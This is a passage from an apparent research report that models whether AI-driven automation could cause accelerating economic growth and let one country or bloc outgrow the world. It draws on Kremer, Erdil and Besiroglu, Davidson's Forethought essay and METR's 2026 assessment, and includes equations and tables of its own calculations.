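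Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that there was a general decline. They argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easier to make than the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters Tasmanians went on making. They also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case Henrich's effect disappears. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the effect disappears only if people learn from nobody but their parents. If people sometimes copy an expert, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. This seems right, since it follows directly from Henrich's equations, but Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper.

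Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing equipment across ten Pacific island groups at the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the tools and scored their complexity. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that each working part earned one point, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people had more tools and more complicated ones.

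In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard and colleagues found the same among 40 small farming and herding societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. However, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only these two supported population as the explanation. Most of the others pointed to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail. Neither supportive study controlled for specialisation, which could produce the same pattern because larger societies have more full-time craftsmen.

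Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used census populations for groups that were in close contact with their neighbours. Their theory depends on the number of people who share information, which could be far larger than the population of any one group. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups developed better skills, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes one that had the opposite result. Participants made paper planes after seeing examples from one, two or four predecessors, and flight distances improved over the generations only for those who saw examples from one predecessor.

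Population probably affects technology in farming and fishing societies, but the evidence from hunter-gatherers is weak. Little of the Tasmanian argument would apply to AI anyway, because Henrich's model is about skills that die out when nobody copies them well enough, and a country with a small AI industry can store designs and software perfectly.

### What changes when regions are in contact

Kremer warns against applying his regional result to modern countries. As long as technology can spread between countries, however long that takes, his model does not imply that those with more people will grow faster. He gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because it is better able to use technology invented elsewhere.

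His population figures for Europe, China and India, which had some contact with each other throughout, illustrate the difference. China, the largest of the three in 200 BC, gained little on the others over the next 2,000 years, and its growth lagged theirs for much of that time. By 1500 its population had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 3.1-fold for Europe and 3.4-fold for India. By 1800 it had grown the most, 7.9-fold, compared with 6.9-fold for Europe and 6.1-fold for India (own calculations).

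Contact can also help a society catch up after isolation has set it back. Britain fell behind mainland Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. In a talk published by Edge (*Jared Diamond Talk*), Diamond argued that larger populations are more likely to come up with any given invention, but that in every society except Tasmania, most new technology came from outside.

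An AI leader would therefore have to keep its technology from spreading to get the Old World's advantage, but perhaps not for thousands of years. In Kremer's model, the gap between two isolated regions depends on how much they have grown since they separated, not on how long ago that was. The Old World's population density doubled about 7.3 times between 10,000 BC and 1500. An economy growing at 3% a year would take about 170 years to double that many times, and one growing at 30% would take about 19 years (own calculations). Even 19 years is a long time to keep a technology from spreading, given that all seven countries in the White House's comparison of AI models were within a year of the American frontier.

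## A fully automated economy: how strong the feedback must be

In a fully automated economy, where AI and robots do all the work, machines would replace people in Kremer's loop between population and ideas. The economy would use output to build more machines, which would make goods and do the research that improves technology.

### Automation without research

Adding machines alone does not take today's economies very far. If capital has a weight of 0.3 in production and labour 0.7, which are common values, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 23%. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, nearly every input would grow whenever a country invested. A simple model of such an economy is

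Y = A × K^(1−γ)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including computers and robots), and γ is the share of inputs that cannot be multiplied, such as land and minerals. With γ at 0.1, doubling the machines raises output by 87%.

The country invests a fraction s of its output in new machines. Ignoring wear and tear,

dK/dt = sY

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of the machine stock, s × A × K^(−γ). Without research progress, technology stays the same and this rate never rises. It is constant when γ is zero, and when γ is 0.1 it falls by about 7% each time the number of machines doubles.

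Growth could still be very fast. In a review of this literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, but automating research alone might not.

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends mostly on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, modelled an economy with no technological progress that spends its savings on artificial workers and ordinary capital. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. Growth in their model is explosive if a machine that replaces one average American worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put the cost at about $15,000, using a central estimate of the computation a human brain does and the hardware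 prices of the time, so a saving rate of 20% is enough.

The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain. An estimate ten times the central figure would raise the cost to $150,000 per worker, and with 20% saving the same formula would then give growth of only about 6% a year (own calculation). Robots would add to the cost. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimate growth of about 18% a year under full automation, which is below the 30% that defines explosive growth but far above anything a large economy has sustained.

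### The condition for acceleration

For growth to keep speeding up, the machines also have to improve technology. Suppose that technology advances at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = δ × K^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ sets the overall speed of research, λ measures how much adding machines speeds it up, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of machines makes research 68% faster. If β is 1.5, doubling the level of technology makes further research 65% slower, unless the country adds machines to compensate.

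Sustained acceleration requires the growth rates of both machines and technology to rise. The growth rate of machines, s × A × K^(−γ), rises only if technology grows more than γ times as fast as the machine stock. The growth rate of technology rises only if technology grows less than λ/β times as fast as the machine stock. Both can be true only if

λ/β > γ

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation. They take an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how quickly ideas get harder to find in the American economy. With that value, growth would accelerate as long as land, minerals and other fixed inputs made up less than 32% of all inputs. They think the real share is well below that, because studies of today's economies find that doubling both labour and capital comes close to doubling output.

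The condition is therefore fairly easy to meet. But it only determines whether growth accelerates, and an acceleration can be so slow that it hardly matters.

### How strong the feedback is

To derive the feedback exponent b, note that the ratio between the growth rates of technology and machines settles down over time. If technology is growing slowly relative to the machines, research speeds up and the ratio rises, and if technology is growing quickly, the ratio falls. It stops changing when

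growth rate of A / growth rate of K = (λ+γ)/(1+β)

From then on, each 1% increase in machines comes with an increase in technology of (λ+γ)/(1+β) percent. The growth rate of machines is proportional to A × K^(−γ), so it rises by (λ+γ)/(1+β) − γ percent, which simplifies to (λ−βγ)/(1+β). Call this 1/m, so that

m = (1+β)/(λ−βγ)

Output is A × K^(1−γ), so the same 1% increase in machines raises it by 1 + 1/m percent. Dividing the rise in the growth rate by the rise in output gives

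b = (1/m)/(1 + 1/m) = 1/(1+m)

If λ = 0.75, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.1, a 1% increase in machines raises technology by 0.34%, the growth rate by 0.24% and output by 1.24%. The exponent is then 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. These values were chosen for this report as an example and are not estimates from the literature.

This is much weaker than the b = 1 of the simplest hyperbola, in which the growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles in size. With b at 0.19, the economy has to become 36 times larger before its growth rate doubles, and about 147,000 times larger before it grows ten times as fast. Starting from 3% growth, output becomes infinite after about 172 years, compared with 33 years when b = 1.

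The table shows how b depends on the assumptions (own calculations).

| Assumptions | b | Each doubling time, relative to the one before | Rise in the growth rate once output is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest hyperbola | 1 | 50% | 100 times |
| λ = 1, β = 0, γ = 0 | 0.50 | 71% | 10 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, γ = 0 | 0.23 | 85% | 2.9 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, γ = 0.1 (the example) | 0.19 | 87% | 2.4 times |
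| λ = 0.75, β = 2.34, γ = 0.1 (λ/β = 0.32) | 0.13 | 91% | 1.9 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, γ = 0.3 | 0.11 | 93% | 1.6 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, γ = 0.5 | 0 | 100% | None |

In this model, b cannot exceed one half unless ideas get easier to find or doubling the machines more than doubles the speed of research. The exponents of 0.9 to 1.4 that Kremer estimated from population history therefore don't apply to an automated economy. His model assumes that population adjusts to better technology at once, but a country has to build its machines out of savings.

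In an automated economy, most of the rise in growth would probably come from the jump when machines replace workers, with later acceleration adding to it slowly. The acceleration still matters to whether one country could dominate, because it would make a leader's lead grow by itself.

### Bottleneck tasks

The model above assumes that machines can do everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) studied what happens when some essential tasks are hard to automate. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the paper, automating research could raise growth or even produce a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. But the tasks that machines cannot improve might hold growth down even when automation is nearly complete, which economists call a Baumol effect. If machines made cars and software almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever still needed human work, and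 the economy could grow only as fast as that part.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even a badly bottlenecked economy could get much larger. Suppose that a fraction f of tasks still needs people and that machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else. Output then rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Part of the gain comes from moving everyone into the remaining tenth of tasks, so that each of those tasks has ten times as many workers. The rest comes from the other nine tenths no longer holding anything back.

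The result is very sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the United States between 0.45 and 0.87, though these measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole, while σ in the formula measures substitution between tasks. Output rises about 66-fold at the lower end and almost 50-million-fold at the upper end (own calculations). The upper figure mainly shows how much the result depends on the assumption of unlimited machine input, a weakness Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. If machines added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold. Computing hardware limits machine input, and all the world's hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million artificial workers.

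This kind of growth would also be temporary. A 100-fold rise over 15 years would be explosive, but if people were still needed for a tenth of tasks afterwards, growth would fall back to the pace those tasks allowed. The reply is a good argument against the view that bottlenecks would keep growth near its present rate, but a much weaker defence of the hyperbolic model, which requires nearly every bottleneck to disappear.

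Unreliable AI could also create bottlenecks. If companies could not trust AI systems to do what they were told, they might keep people in charge of important decisions, and those decisions would limit output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which a quarter of tasks stay with humans and σ is one third. By the formula, output would rise only eightfold, or 11% a year if spread over 20 years (own calculation). They accept that this would probably block explosive growth, but think both numbers are unfavourable and judge the outcome unlikely.

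### Other objections to explosive growth

Before his work on one country outgrowing the rest, Tom Davidson wrote a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance at 30% this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the bottleneck paper, reviewed the report and was among those who raised regulation as a possible limit. For example, governments might restrict large training runs or require human supervision in hospitals and courts.

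Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the money and military power at stake would make such rules hard to sustain worldwide. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s Britain had given up the policy. This reply is reasonable for the world economy as a whole, but a single country could still lose the lead if its own rules held it back while others went ahead.

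Another objection is that automation will take so long that growth never looks explosive. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition could take 80 years, because even the largest plausible gap in computing needs between the easiest and hardest tasks would close within 30 or 40 years. They also point out that automating the last tasks is worth the most, since it removes the last bottlenecks. If machines took over another 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast at the end.

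Fixed resources are a more serious problem. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, until slowing population growth became a bottleneck. From that single case, Erdil and Besiroglu use a rough statistical rule to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. Their final estimate is lower, partly because the world's land and energy could support at least a hundredfold increase in output even without gains in efficiency.

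But an economy growing at 30% a year would use up a hundredfold margin in under 18 years. With b at 0.19, its growth rate would rise only 2.4-fold by then (own calculations). That margin allows a burst of very fast growth but not much acceleration, unless output per hectare and per kilowatt-hour also rises.

Research may also be harder than Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because their model of artificial workers reaches 30% growth without any research progress. They are right if the workers are cheap enough. But without research progress the growth rate would not keep rising, so this objection matters more for hyperbolic growth than for fast growth.

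Official statistics might also not capture the change, for instance because many digital goods are free. This effect has been small so far. In one estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, counting free content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014. Erdil and Besiroglu also suspect that those who expect people to insist on human-made goods underestimate an AI that could replace people in most kinds of work.

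Overall, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They warn against being much more confident either way, because the argument extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Research in several fields at once

In the one-equation model, all research adds to a single stock of technology. But in practice, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive.

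In the model, automation strengthens both technological feedback between research fields, such as software and chips, and economic feedback, in which output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The condition λ/β > γ is a simple case of this. When there are several fields, feedback from the others can make up the shortfall in a field whose own feedback is too weak.

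They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

The six-year result is very different from the slow acceleration at b = 0.19, probably mainly because the simulation builds on the recent pace of AI progress, which has been much faster than that of technology in general. Whether the rest of the economy would keep up depends on how far 5% automation elsewhere can reduce the need for factories, power stations and human labour, so the six-year figure is best read as what the feedback could do under favourable assumptions.

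Forethought's rough estimate is a 50% chance that AI improving its own software would be enough to sustain accelerating AI progress. It puts the chance at about 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI producing more chips. These figures are judgments, and they concern progress in AI, which could accelerate for some time before GDP did. They also suggest that a country couldn't count on pulling ahead quickly, because the software loop, which needs no new factories, is the least certain to keep going.

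### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing.

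METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

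The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

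Better training methods could also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. But the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes about a year of them. They are therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference.

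A separate estimate is based on the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies research output per person more than doubled, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

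The American national accounts show nothing comparable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is strong, but growth in the second quarter was 2.2%, and the average of the two, 3.2% (own calculation), is close to the average since 1947, which Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts at 3.1%. Single quarters also vary too much to reveal a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the last.

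Econbrowser notes that America's heavy spending on AI has raised its output less than one might expect, because much of the money was spent on imported equipment. Some of the resulting growth therefore appears in the GDP of the countries that make the equipment.

Productivity figures are similar. Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but by only 2.1% over the whole year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

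None of this is strong evidence against explosive growth later, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and, in models with bottlenecks, most of the gain comes when machines take over the last tasks. So far, though, the evidence for feedback comes from AI companies and their software. The other half of the loop, in which machines build more machines, would have to show up in factories, but American manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

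## Forethought's 2025 model: rival economies on the same accelerating path

If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger of two economies grows faster, and its lead widens without any further advantage. Davidson's essay for Forethought, published in August 2025, applies this to countries. He assumes that every country can automate both mental and physical work. He starts with countries that neither trade nor share technology, then adds complications one at a time.

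### Two economies with no contact

Each country in the model follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the country's initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Growth is hyperbolic with a feedback exponent b of 1, so a country's growth rate is proportional to its output.

The equation is easier to understand upside down. Dividing one by each side gives

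1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − kt

The reciprocal of output, 1/Y, therefore falls by k every year in every country, so the difference between two countries' reciprocals never changes. The larger economy has the smaller reciprocal, which reaches zero first. At that point the larger economy's output is infinite, while the smaller economy's is still finite.

Suppose American output is 25, British output is 3, and the American economy starts growing at 3% a year. Then k is 0.0012 (own calculation).

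| Years | US output | 1/US output | UK output | 1/UK output | Ratio of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.0400 | 3.00 | 0.3333 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 0.0280 | 3.11 | 0.3213 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 62.5 | 0.0160 | 3.23 | 0.3093 | 19.3 |
| 30 | 250 | 0.0040 | 3.36 | 0.2973 | 74 |
| 33 | 2,500 | 0.0004 | 3.40 | 0.2937 | 734 |

American output would become infinite after 33.3 years. British output would then be 3.41, only about 14% more than at the start. A rival closer in size to America would grow more. Davidson puts China at around 20% of world output, and an economy that started at 20 would reach 100 in the same time.

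The equation describes the present world badly. It implies that if the United States grew at 3%, Britain would grow at 0.36%, and most small countries would hardly grow at all. In reality, small countries often grow faster than large ones because they use goods and ideas from elsewhere. Davidson himself calls the basic version unrealistic. It describes what would happen if countries were sealed off from each other, and most of his essay is about how close a leading country could get to those conditions.

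### How much the leader has to grow

An automated economy would also probably have an exponent below 1. The model in the previous section gave an exponent of about 0.19 in its worked example, and normally no more than 0.5. A lower exponent means weaker feedback. The leader still pulls away, but only after growing far more.

For any b above 0, the quantity that falls at the same rate in every country is Y^(−b):

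Y(t)^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − bkt

Let q be the leader's output divided by the follower's at the start, r the same ratio at some later date, and M the factor by which the leader has grown in between. The difference between the two countries' values of Y^(−b) is the same at both dates, which gives

q^b − 1 = M^(−b) × (r^b − 1)

and therefore

M = ((r^b − 1)/(q^b − 1))^(1/b)

For example, if q = 1.25, r = 99 and b = 1, then M = 98/0.25 = 392. The table shows how much the leader's output must multiply before it is 99 times the follower's. These figures are this report's own calculations, and the essay contains no similar ones.

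| Ratio at the start | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (51 to 49) | 2,400-fold | 196,000-fold | 230 billion-fold |
| 1.25 (25 to 20) | 392-fold | 5,750-fold | 39 million-fold |
| 3 (75 to 25) | 49-fold | 149-fold | 8,700-fold |

The middle row roughly represents the United States against China at market exchange rates, using Davidson's figures. With b at 0.2, American output would have to grow 39 million-fold before it reached 99 times China's, and by then Chinese output would have grown about 500,000-fold.

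It seems very unlikely that either economy could grow that much on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the world's land and energy could support at least a hundredfold increase in output without gains in efficiency. After growing a hundredfold, a leader that started 1.25 times as large as its rival would be 26 times as large with b at 1, 4.8 times as large with b at 0.5, and only 1.7 times as large with b at 0.2 (own calculations). So with weak feedback, the argument is still correct about the equation's long-run result, but the economy would probably hit some limit long before the lead became decisive.

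A big initial lead helps much more. If the leader began at three times its rival's size, it would be 11 times its rival's size after hundredfold growth, even with b at 0.2. The feedback could turn a substantial lead into something close to dominance, but that lead would have to come from something else, such as automating first.

The constant k does not appear in the formula for M. If automation made every country grow ten times as fast from the same day, the leader would need the same amount of growth but would achieve it sooner. A general boom does not raise the leader's share unless the boom keeps accelerating.

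Davidson concludes that the required growth rate is a doubling of output every couple of years. He imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead because both countries move along the same path. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as the follower's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

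This works only if the two-year doublings last for the whole 14 years. On the b = 1 curve, starting from 3% growth, the leader would be 6.8 times as large as the follower when its doubling time first fell to two years. By the time it was 128 times as large, it would be growing fast enough to double about every month (own calculations). Davidson would not rule out such fast growth. He estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and he finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

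### Growth that accelerates without becoming infinite

The equation eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, but it could still be a good model over a limited period. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) about equations of this type for AI capabilities instead of GDP. He compares a hyperbola to an exponential, which is a good model for the early growth of a population that later levels off. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen.

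Ord also shows that growth can be superexponential and remain finite at every date. If a quantity A grows according to dA/dt = A log(A), it follows

A(t) = A0^(e^t)

This path eventually exceeds every exponential but never becomes infinite. Two economies on it would still diverge, because the ratio between them would be q^(e^t), which grows without limit (own calculation).

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has an earlier toy example in which the economy follows E(t) = e^(t^n), with n above 1, and one group is further along the curve than another, which could be the rest of the world. With n = 2, both groups' growth rates rise by the same number of percentage points each year. The gap between their growth rates therefore stays constant, and the ratio of their outputs grows exponentially (own calculation), much as it did for the countries in the historical record that kept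 a steady lead. This means the leader's advantage does not depend on output becoming infinite in finite time.

Davidson's argument depends on growth continuing to accelerate, and on this point Ord's paper is less favourable to him. Ord stresses the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Output can head towards infinity only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and he expects a superexponential period to end when the generation time cannot get any shorter. In a whole economy, the loop includes building power stations, mines and robot factories. If a robot factory could never build a copy of itself in less than six months, the leader would reach its top growth rate first and pull further ahead until the follower reached the same rate. After that, the ratio between their outputs would stay constant.

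### Why a leader needs more than half

The calculations so far assume that each country grows on its own resources. Davidson points out that countries that trade extensively work more like one economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. For the next step, he also ignores the leader's head start and assumes that every country begins accelerating at the same time.

Say the United States produces 25 units of output and all other countries together produce 75. If the others trade with one another but not with the United States, their combined economy initially grows three times as fast as the American one. The reciprocal of their output starts at 0.0133, and the reciprocal of American output starts at 0.04. When theirs reaches zero, the American one has fallen by the same amount, to 0.0267, so American output has risen only to 37.5 (own calculation). The American share of world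 output is then approaching zero, even though the United States, with the same technology, would have outgrown every other country if all had stayed separate.

This leads to Davidson's rule that a country or bloc can be sure of outgrowing the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. No coalition of the others can then be as large. The leader could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, even though it would lose a good deal of output at first. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, and agree only to trade that kept it on course to outgrow its partners.

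Davidson doubts that a leader with a quarter of world output could instead reach half through clever deals with individual countries. If talks broke down, the leader would shrink relative to the united rest of the world, so its bargaining position would be weak. Everyone might also see an obvious deal as fair, in which the gains from trade leave each country's share of output unchanged. And the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade over the past hundred years.

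These are good reasons if the rest of the world acts together. But a coalition only has to be larger than the leader, so it need not include everybody. The European Union and China together produce about a third of world output at market rates, which would be enough to outgrow an isolated United States. If the other large economies didn't form a group larger than the United States, it could outgrow all of them starting from a quarter of world output. A leader would want more than half of world output to be safe, but could manage with less if its rivals were divided.

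The pooling argument also assumes that trading partners share ideas as well as goods. In Kremer's model, a larger population grows faster because everyone in it can use everyone else's inventions. Countries that traded goods but guarded their best technology would get only part of that benefit. A bloc of China, India, Europe and Japan might well be like this, and it would then grow more slowly than its 75% share of world output would suggest.

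### The United States and its allies

No country produces half of world output today. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share through its lead in AI, and cites Britain's eightfold rise as support, though this is weak evidence. He thinks China could too if it led instead, especially if developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) required a massive industrial build-out.

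A bloc of countries might already produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson's rough shares at market exchange rates are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out.

With a majority this thin, 50.5% against 49.5%, the bloc would also have to grow about 4,850-fold to reach 99% of world output if b is 1, and about 790,000-fold if b is 0.5 (own calculations). Small changes in membership, or a slightly higher saving rate on the other side, could easily reverse the outcome before then.

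At purchasing power parity, the bloc does not have a majority of world output. Even all the economies that the IMF classes as advanced, plus India, would have only 47.6%. Adding Brazil and Mexico would bring the total to 51.6% (own calculations).

Neither measure of GDP quite suits this model, because GDP includes restaurant meals and haircuts, which do not help to build robots. The relevant measure should be a country's share of the things that produce further growth, such as chips, electricity, machine tools and skilled researchers. By AI computing capacity, the United States alone would be far above half, with about 74% of the world total in May 2025 according to an uncertain White House figure. China would presumably compare much better on steel or factory output.

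The bloc could produce nearly all of the world's output without any one country producing most of it. If the bloc reached 99% of world output and its members kept their present shares within it, the United States would produce 49% of the world's output (own calculation).

### Could the winning bloc split again?

Davidson raises another difficulty for blocs. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, then by the more-than-half rule, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only among themselves. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on with ever smaller groups. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group, because a world in which nobody gets left behind could be better for them than a temporary place among the winners.

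He gives four reasons why this might not stop a bloc from forming:

- Its members might simply accept the risk, as people who stage a coup do, although they make it likelier that somebody will later overthrow them.
- They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and expect that no smaller group among them would find a similar cause for excluding the rest.
- AI might let them make binding promises never to split.
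- The group might be a single country, whose government could stop 51% of its own economy from breaking away.

Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government power the most convincing. The reply about government power seems right for a country, as long as the government stays in control, but it doesn't work for a bloc of independent states, which would have to rely on ideology or promises. That would be difficult for the American-led bloc, because the United States produces 25 of its 50.5. If it grew slightly more than its allies, it would hold a majority within the bloc and could outgrow them as well. Allied governments would have to trust the current American government and every later one.

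The objection is less worrying because so much growth is required. With b at 1, a group of 51 would need to grow 2,400-fold to be 99 times as large as the other 49. If 26 of them then outgrew the other 25 to the same extent, their total growth would be nearly 6 million-fold (own calculation). An economy would probably reach its physical limits before many such rounds. Still, the prospect of losing even one round might make a country refuse.

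### Davidson's conclusion

After considering these objections, Davidson calls the argument "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc. But it now requires the leader to have more than half of world output, accept lower output for a time, act as a coordinated whole, and try hard to stop its technology from spreading. He is least sure about the last condition, because followers can copy inventions that the leader had to make from scratch.

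Coordination is difficult because a leader's companies and its government would want different things. In a hypothetical example, the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and a company in the leading country sells a robot design abroad. The sale raises the leader's output by 2 and everyone else's by 6, so the leader's share of world output falls from 60% to 57.4%. The company keeps the profit and has no reason to care about the share. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many such sales, which would make its own country poorer in the short run.

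Davidson says the government could in principle allow the sale and charge foreigners for everything they would learn from it, which would leave both sides better off and protect the country's lead. He thinks this would take very impressive coordination. Blocking trade also might not benefit the leader in the long run. If growth eventually levelled off, the leader would have a larger share of a world economy that might be smaller than it would have been with open trade.

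He does not think the United States is currently coordinated enough to do any of this. Its companies compete to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer so that their own country could dominate. He describes two ways this could change. The most likely, he thinks, is that the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips until they have outgrown authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, which would let the group block whatever trade it wanted.

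Davidson is "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90% of world output. If either did reach 90%, he thinks it could probably make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. The result also depends on the strength of the feedback, b, which the essay does not estimate. A leader that started with 56% of world output and kept all its technology to itself would reach 90% after growing 29-fold if b were 1, but only after growing about 174,000-fold if b were 0.2 (own calculations). With feedback that weak, the leader would need a large head start as well as perfect secrecy.

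## A head start measured in months or years

A leader can pull far ahead without hyperbolic growth if it automates first. Suppose the follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, but D years later. The follower's output today then equals the leader's output D years ago. If L(t) is the leader's output at time t,

leader's output / follower's output = L(t) / L(t − D)

The ratio between the two economies is the factor by which the leader has grown during the lag. With a one-year lag, the leader is 3% larger than the follower if it grew by 3% over the past year, and ten times as large if it grew tenfold. If the leader's output doubles every d years, a lag of D years gives a ratio of 2^(D/d). The feedback exponent b affects this ratio only by changing how fast the leader grows.

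Davidson's 128-fold lead is this rule applied to a lag of 14 years and a doubling time of two years. The weak step is the 14-year lag. American output is about 1.5 times China's at market exchange rates, and 14 years is roughly the time an economy growing at 3% a year takes to become 50% larger. At purchasing power parity China's output is larger, and the same method puts the United States ten years behind (own calculations). *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode, similarly suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so that conversion would put Britain's technology 90 years behind, which nobody believes. A head start in automation depends on when countries automate, and those dates could be much closer together.

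The table shows what lags of different lengths require (own calculations).

| Lag | Doubling time for a 10-fold ratio | Doubling time for a 100-fold ratio | Ratio if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55 days | 27 days | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 3.6 months | 55 days | 2 |
| 2 years | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 4 |
| 10 years | 3 years | 18 months | 1,024 |

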